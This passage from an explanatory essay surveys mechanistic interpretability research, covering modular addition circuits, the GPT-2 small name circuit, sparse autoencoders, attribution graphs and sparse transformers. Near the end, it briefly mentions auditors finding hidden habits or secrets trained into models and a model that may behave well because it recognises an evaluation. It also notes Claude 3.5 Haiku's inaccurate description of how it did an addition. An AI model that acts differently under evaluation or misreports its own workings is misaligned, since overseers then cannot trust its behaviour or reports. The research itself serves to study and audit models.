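A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so finding the remainder takes no separate step.

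One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but it leaves almost no margin for error. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. A higher frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps round the circle, one short of a full turn, so it also scores about 0.9985.

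The network's solution is to add several frequencies together. With k = 35, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99, which cancels nearly all of its score from k = 14. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the final score for c is close to

α₁₄cos(w₁₄(a + b − c)) + α₃₅cos(w₃₅(a + b − c)) + … + α₅₂cos(w₅₂(a + b − c))

where the α's are fixed weights. Only the right answer gets the maximum from all five terms. If the weights were all 1, it would score 5, and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

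### What a reader can foresee

Several predictions follow from the formula without any calculation. Raising a by one and lowering b by one doesn't change a + b, so no score should change. Deleting a frequency should harm the network's performance only if it is one of the five the network uses. Nanda and colleagues tested the predictions about frequencies by ablation. Removing any of the five made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five from the scores reduced the network's average error, which was already tiny, by 70%. The formula also accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores across all inputs and answers.

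Readers can follow the main idea without the identities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this idea as representing numbers by rotations and then composing the rotations. A person who thinks of a clock hand turning by a and then by b can tell that the order doesn't matter and that passing the top causes no problem. Picturing a clock, which most people learned to read as children, is therefore enough to meet de Regt's test.

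Such predictions need care, though, because many would be true of any network that adds correctly. Someone who knew only the task could say that 41 + 59 must get the same answer as 40 + 60. Someone who also knew the circuit could predict that the scores should match too, so the network should favour the right answer equally strongly in both cases. This prediction is characteristic of the mechanism, and it is false for some very similar networks.

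### The same sums by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of them they held attention constant, which makes it harder for a network to multiply cosines and sines together. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to work with the point halfway between a and b. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 4 to 10. Every total has a line of its own through the centre, so a network can find the total by finding the line. Zhong and colleagues named this method Pizza, because the lines cut the circle into slices, and called the method that adds angles Clock. Under Pizza, the score for c from one frequency is

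|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour face it has a large effect on the score of the right answer:

| Sum | Score of the right answer under Clock | Score of the right answer under Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle isn't opposite on the others. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three. For single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network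 with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b.

People who had learned different accounts would therefore disagree about how the scores change when a goes up by one and b goes down by one, even though both networks add correctly. A test of whether someone understands one of these networks should cover the scores as well as the answers.

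*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the division into two algorithms. The team downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. In both networks the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and not the bare circle that sums of angles would form. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. This need not contradict what Zhong and colleagues measured, since they looked at the final scores and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at an earlier stage.

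The disagreement arose where the original account had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the layer of neurons computes what the trigonometric identities require. Their account matched the scores well and described the beginning and end of the process, but it left out part of the middle, so by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition it was not yet a complete mechanistic explanation.

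McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks at a higher level. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The networks do something similar with less precise information. Each frequency favours a group of candidates, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. The number of frequencies needed should then grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several designs. This account omits detail about individual neurons but lets a reader predict roughly how a network for a much larger modulus would work.

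*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles themselves a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric scheme in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

For several years, networks that multiply looked much harder to understand, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the mathematical tool researchers had chosen. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3; for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder of 8 after division by 7. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. The same networks became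 intelligible once researchers described them in terms that suited the task, much as de Regt would expect.

The account of modular addition passes the recognition test on the answers and the role of each frequency for anyone who can read a clock. It does less well on the scores. A reader who expects them to stay the same when a and b move in opposite directions will be roughly right about networks with ordinary attention but badly wrong about those with constant attention. It also helps that mathematicians had understood modular addition for centuries before anyone trained a network to do it, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of judging loan applications.

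### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A proof can cover every possible input, while ablation tests an explanation only on the changes that researchers think of making. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

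One can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations but doesn't require understanding how the network works. Someone who does understand it can skip most of the cases. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so there is no need to check every order separately.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
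| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the division into separate pathways and ignore order | 34 million | 95% |
| Also use the account of how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70% |

The guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter because the account isn't perfectly faithful. Gross and colleagues found that for certain proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the account more closely. The parts of the weights that don't fit are small and look like noise. They do little damage in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them, and these worst-case errors accumulate from one part to the next. This accumulation is a serious obstacle for networks with many layers without a further explanation of why the noise stays harmless.

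*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that such proofs can grade the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. They can also settle disputes that averages would hide. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account from modular addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a set of objects. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks of that kind and reported a different mechanism. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested a third account on 100 networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on this account guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which did not fit the account. Proofs based on Stander's mechanism gave no useful guarantee for any network.

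Compact proofs and the recognition test are both based on the idea that understanding saves calculation, but they measure different things. Even the shortest proof in the table takes a computer about two million operations, and a person could check that the software ran correctly without being able to predict anything about the network. A proof can be used to evaluate an explanation, but someone still has to test whether readers can use that explanation.

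### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines a task that a language model learned from ordinary text, rather than an exercise set by researchers, such as modular addition or finding the largest number. The model, GPT-2 small, is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A head is a single attention operation, which copies information from selected earlier words. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name of the recipient, here Mary. It is called indirect object identification because the recipient is the indirect object of the sentence.

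The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The average gap between the two scores is 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. These figures compare only the two names. Among all possible words, the model gives the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own set of sentences, probably because it counts the model as right only when the correct name ranks above every other word.

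Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the scores, replacing each head's output in turn with its output for sentences containing three unrelated names. They then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on, and found 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Heads | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
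| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
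| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are out of action |

The whole circuit amounts to a short rule: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The signal about "John" consisted mostly of a position in the sentence rather than the name. Patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads so that they pointed to a different position reduced the gap between the two scores by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

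To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, the researchers applied mean ablation to every head outside it. The gap between the two scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the 26 heads recover 87% of it. That figure slightly overstates how much the circuit explains, because the researchers left the ordinary layers of neurons running and didn't explain them. The model can't do the task when all of those layers after the first are switched off.

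### What its discoverers did not foresee

According to the short rule, the name movers supply the answer, so the model should fail without them. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the gap between the scores shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads, which normally do various things, had taken over the copying. The researchers suspect that this results from training with random parts switched off, which favors networks that still work when parts fail. They hadn't expected the negative name movers either, and speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

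The backup heads show that removing a part may change very little even when that part normally contributes to the behavior, because another part takes over. Wang and colleagues so added a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do about the same damage to both. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for combinations that would fail the test, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original gap.

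Their account did yield one good prediction about inputs. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John handing over a bottle of milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

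For the recognition test, this prediction is stronger evidence than any number of correct guesses about ordinary sentences. Any English speaker would complete those with "Mary" and expect a language model to do the same, without knowing about the circuit. But the sentence about the milk is also easy for an English speaker, who would have little reason to expect the model to struggle with it. Someone who knows the rule can see at once why the model might fail, though not how often it will. Wang and colleagues admit that a determined person could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in them.

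The account of GPT-2 small helps a reader predict what the model will do with new sentences of this type, but it is much less reliable for predicting what happens when someone alters the model. De Jong and De Haro distinguish the what-if questions of people who operate a device from those of people who design it, and this account is more useful for the operator's questions. An engineer who relied on the short rule to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences correctly would delete the three heads that copy the name, but the model would still complete nearly all of them correctly.

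## Features and circuits in large models

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together complete one kind of sentence, but some of these heads do other things in other texts. Components with several functions are poor units for an explanation, so researchers have looked for better units within the activations, and then for the connections among those units.

Someone who studies the results may be able to say what a learned feature represents and where it will be active. She may be able to follow how a set of features produced one answer to one prompt. Or she may be able to predict what the model will do with a new prompt, as the recognition test requires. Experiments show that people can often name features, at least in vision models, and researchers have traced the computation behind some individual answers. The evidence that people can predict a model's behavior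 comes mostly from arithmetic and from small models, and one direct test on ordinary prompts found no benefit from tools that read activations.

### Rewriting activations as a short list

Neurons probably mix meanings because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, auxiliary network that tries to undo it. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, it takes the list h of a layer's activations and computes

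z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and f usually turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the amount of one learned feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in activation space. The second line approximates the original activations by adding up these directions in the amounts listed in z. The dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as there are neurons.

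Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a certain quantity as small as possible across a huge number of activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write it as a reconstruction error plus a penalty. With the usual penalty it is

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term sums the squared differences between the real and reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty on every feature in use, weighted by α. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features slightly, and nobody could interpret the result. Designers also have to control the lengths of the directions in D, because otherwise training could shrink every z and lengthen the directions to compensate.

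Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with activation 3, and a dictionary has three directions of length 1: the first neuron alone, the second neuron alone, and an equal mixture of the two. Representing the activations with the first two directions gives a sparsity penalty of (3 + 3)α = 6α. The mixture represents the same activations with a single coefficient of about 4.2, so the penalty is about 4.2α. If the two neurons are often active together, training will tend to keep an entry for the mixture, which may correspond to something a person can name.

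The penalty also removes weak features from the list, whether or not the model uses them. If a feature's direction is at right angles to the others and its true amount is t, the amount z that minimises (t − z)² + αz is t − α/2, or zero if t is smaller than α/2. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest amounts.

Researchers have to label features separately, because the methods for finding them don't produce names. They run the model on a large collection of text and look at the passages where a feature is most active and at the words it makes more likely. A person or a language model then writes a label. For example, Hanna and colleagues show a feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects.

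### Naming a feature and finding it again

A good label should help people find the feature in new material. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision models. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on very broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks.

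For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that mattered most to a model's classification. Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps of where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activity scored 50, which counts as chance, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. In a separate task, people described a feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

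| Model | Training | Score for finding the feature | Confidence in the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller model | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71 | 3.68 |

People did much better than chance at finding features in every model. But the features of all four foundation models, which are about the size of ViT-B, were harder to find than ViT-B's. People's descriptions of those features also fitted the photographs less well and agreed less with one another. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they were worst at finding. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*,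 report nearly the same scores for 228 participants, so their abstract probably describes the same clicking experiment rather than a replication.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's scores and its performance on any of three vision tasks, so their results don't show that more capable models have stranger features. Features were easier to find when their activity was concentrated in one part of the image. Neither result is very secure, because the study included only six models.

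The clicking task improves on older experiments, in which people chose which of two new images activated a unit more strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated the older task but replaced the most informative example images with almost uninformative ones. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out one image by working out what the unit did not respond to.

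Knowing what a feature responds to is enough to predict the feature's response, but not the model's output. Someone who knows that a feature responds to turtle shells can predict that it will respond to the shell in a new photograph without knowing whether the model will call the animal a turtle, because that also depends on what the other features contribute.

Labels for language features are also often too general. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active for all twelve, though a reader would expect that of a feature labelled "say 'during'". Each such feature was active in only some of the contexts that call for the word, and the features became more specialised as the dictionary grew.

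### Linking the features behind one answer

Many of the features active on a prompt have no effect on the answer, and the answer usually depends on features in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Most of the graph's scores are for steps inside the network, so it is not an input attribution, despite its name.

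The graphs use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, rather than reconstructing a layer's activations as an autoencoder does. Both use only a few features at a time. In the version Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the output of every later layer. They trained 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on average about 235 are active at each word or piece of a word.

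Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On a test that left out the easiest predictions, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next word in only 50% of cases. To study one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact for it. They keep attention fixed at the pattern the original model used and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce as separate error terms, which nobody can interpret.

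Once these are fixed, the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the combined strength of the direct routes from s to t. The influences that reach a feature add up, and it becomes active if the total is above its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.2 receives 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which makes 3. A reader can see at a glance that removing the first influence would leave 1 and switch the feature off.

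The graph for a real prompt, even a short one, can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove nine tenths of the items in a graph and lose about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but that often leaves hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections. They then group items with similar roles by hand, so the diagram that most readers see has only a few boxes. They check the diagram by suppressing the features in one box in the original model and seeing whether the rest changes as the diagram implies.

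One such diagram explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". If so, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when Lindsey and colleagues tried it. The full graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas is not the only one.

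### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" gave one of the clearest graphs, with three parallel paths. One deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another deals with rough size, going from "about 36" and "about 60" to "the sum is about 92". A third, of intermediate precision, narrows down the size. No path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

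The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It may seem a roundabout method, but there is a reason for it. Imagine a feature that tries to detect in one step whether two numbers add up to 5. It receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. Whatever u and v are,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

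Both brackets on the left must be positive, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An earlier step has to detect particular combinations.

The graph is more useful for predicting the effects of interfering with the model than for predicting its answers to other sums, since anyone can tell that 46 + 59 also ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. If that were right, suppressing the features for the final 6 should also disrupt the carrying, and the answer would probably drop into the eighties. In the graph, a separate path determines the sum's approximate size, so the answer should stay in the nineties and only the last digit should be wrong. When Ameisen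 and colleagues suppressed those features, the model answered 98.

They could explain the 8 afterwards, since a model that had lost the 6 might add 9 to itself and get 18. By the same reasoning, though, suppressing the 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore supported a correct prediction about the kind of error but not about the exact digit, and the recognition test requires only a correct prediction about the kind of error. However, the people who judged what the graph implied had also drawn it.

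The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. A reader who understood the feature could have predicted this change, but it would have been much harder to predict that a citation would use the feature at all. The researchers found such cases by inspecting passages in which the feature was active, and they don't know how the model detects that a passage calls for addition.

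Arithmetic is unusually easy to study this way because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can plot exactly which pairs activate a given feature. Before they made these plots, they relied on reading passages and made many mistakes, such as thinking that a feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They have no comparable list of every possible input for features about refusals or illnesses.

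The connections between features also made sense across the whole range of additions. In other subjects, Ameisen and colleagues found the general connections hard to interpret, partly because two features can be strongly connected even if they are never active together.

### Prompts that give no useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, adds that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

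The figure of a quarter measures how satisfied the researchers were, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction by someone else. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their graphs by altering the model, computing automatic scores and using their own judgement. In these checks, the graphs predicted the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later but much worse many layers later. An engineer who wants to modify the model should therefore trust a graph less the more layers there are between her change and the effect she wants.

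Some failures are known to occur because the method takes attention as given, so it can't explain an answer that depends on how the model directed its attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this choice to features for text that follows the label "(B)" but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. If someone reordered the options, a reader would have to rely on their own knowledge of the history to predict the new letter.

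More people can now practise on such graphs, because Hanna and colleagues' software draws them for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can run it from a web page without writing code. Each graph covers only one prompt, whereas Yin and colleagues look for a single circuit for a whole task. They record the activity of features on many inputs and use regression to find a small set of earlier features that predicts each later one. On benchmark tasks, this recovered circuits about as accurately as methods that alter the model, with much less computation. A circuit for a task seems more useful than a graph for a prompt for predicting what a model will do, although regression finds dependencies and doesn't measure the causal effect of each connection.

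### AI agents predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps to predict its behaviour on changed prompts. This is a test of simulatability, but AI agents rather than people made the predictions.

Their procedure, CHIVE, first finds something to predict. A language model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour. Most of the prompts come from real users. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects responses to each version. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that multiplied a random fraction by a number called "max", rounded down, and added a number called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result can be any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses.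 When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

For each test question, a predictor saw the original exchange and one of these edits, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. The edits that had little effect were still plausible, because the investigating agent had selected each one as worth trying.

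One predictor worked from the transcript alone. The others could also consult a tool up to five times:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 places in the text.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe activations in words, gave a description for each of up to 32 places.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, replied to whatever the predictor asked.

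The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. No tool made its predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when another AI system spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for using the tools.

The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating an integer between min and max, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the output missed the cause or suggested a wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But among the claims whose edits had changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated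 the causal link for only 0.6%. A list of accurate names can evidently fail to help a predictor say what depends on what.

The tools did not include attribution graphs, which are meant to show those dependencies. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter activations, because altering the model is close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. They accept that access to circuits might help even though lists of active features did not. The result also leaves open whether the tools would help people. A language model may be better than most people at guessing from the transcript, which would leave less for a tool to add.

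The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier experiments, in which auditors looked for an odd habit or secret that researchers had trained into a model. The hidden concept stood out in those experiments because nothing in the prompt mentioned it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the difficulty is to pick it out from everything else there. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the work, one of the researchers calls the work a fair test that lowered their opinion of the tools. The researcher still expects the tools to be most useful where nobody can run a clean experiment, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised an evaluation.

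An investigation costs about one or two dollars, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since run the procedure on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to collect more data. It should be practical to ask people the same questions and give some of them an attribution graph.

### Networks trained to have fewer connections

OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit came from a different approach, training a network to be easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

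The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still meet a set standard with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the model better, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the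 most capable models.

They worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. One circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, two. An attention operation averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A later attention operation compares this average with a threshold and makes two closing brackets more likely if the average is higher.

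Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else, and the threshold is 0.07. In a passage of 20 words and symbols, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so the model closes both simple and nested lists correctly. But in a passage of 50 words and symbols, a nested list's two opening brackets average only 0.04, so the model will close it as if it were a simple list. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make the model close that list as if it were nested.

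Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both fooled the model. Very long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who understands the averaging can see that length matters without doing the division. A programmer who knew only that the model usually closes brackets correctly would have little reason to suspect this. The result is clearer evidence of foresight than the addition case because it concerns how an intact model responds to new prompts. However, it comes from a small model and from people who had just spent a day working on the circuit.

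Even here, the researchers had to know what to look for. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

Gao and colleagues have also made a first attempt to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used an ordinary model with only four layers.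 For the most capable models, they suggest training a sparse model on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, because covering everything such a model can do would take too much computation.

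## Explanations that are intelligible but wrong

Gao and colleagues tested their explanation of the bracket circuit by writing prompts that should fool the model if the explanation was right. Most people who receive an explanation judge it only by whether it makes sense to them, but an explanation can make sense and still be wrong about the network.

### The feeling of having understood

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that people accept explanations largely because the explanations feel right, and often stop looking once they have this feeling. Galen's diagnosis of melancholy as an excess of black bile must have been very satisfying, and Darwin found natural selection satisfying too. Trout distinguishes genuine from counterfeit understanding, which feel the same, and holds that the feeling is a valid sign of genuine understanding only when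 the explanation is accurate.

He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, the tendency to think one could have predicted something after learning how it turned out. Hindsight is a particular danger with networks because people usually see an explanation together with the output it explains. If a lender tells Tomas that his debts caused the refusal, he will probably find that obvious, but he might have found it just as obvious if the lender had blamed his income.

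In reply, de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, read Trout as dismissing understanding altogether, and defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, answered that de Regt had overlooked the distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. Trout writes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and de Regt likewise holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. They disagree about what is needed instead, with Trout asking for accuracy and de Regt for skill in using an intelligible theory, together with the adequacy and consistency that CUP requires.

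A person can go wrong with an explanation of a network in two ways. She may only imagine that she can reason with it, or she may reason with it well although it is false. The recognition test detects the first error, because she will fail to foresee the explanation's consequences. It doesn't detect the second, because it tests whether she can see what the explanation implies, not whether the network behaves that way.

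### People who think they can explain a zip

Psychologists have measured how often people wrongly believe they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate their understanding of how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

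Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that participants' ratings of their initial knowledge dropped sharply as they rated it again after each stage, and that many were shocked by their own ignorance. Keil calls this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

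These experiments support Trout's worry better than his own evidence does. He relied on research into overconfidence in general, and Ylikoski points out that critics have since attacked the methods of that research. The criticisms don't apply to Keil's experiments, which concern explanations in particular.

Keil suggests several causes, most of which apply when someone studies a circuit diagram. People confuse what they can read off an object in front of them with what they know. Similarly, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that participants lost most of their advantage once the attribution bars disappeared. People also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. Someone who has learned that name mover heads copy names may feel she knows how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, even if she has no idea how a head finds the name it copies. And people rarely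 have to explain things, so they get little practice at noticing when they can't.

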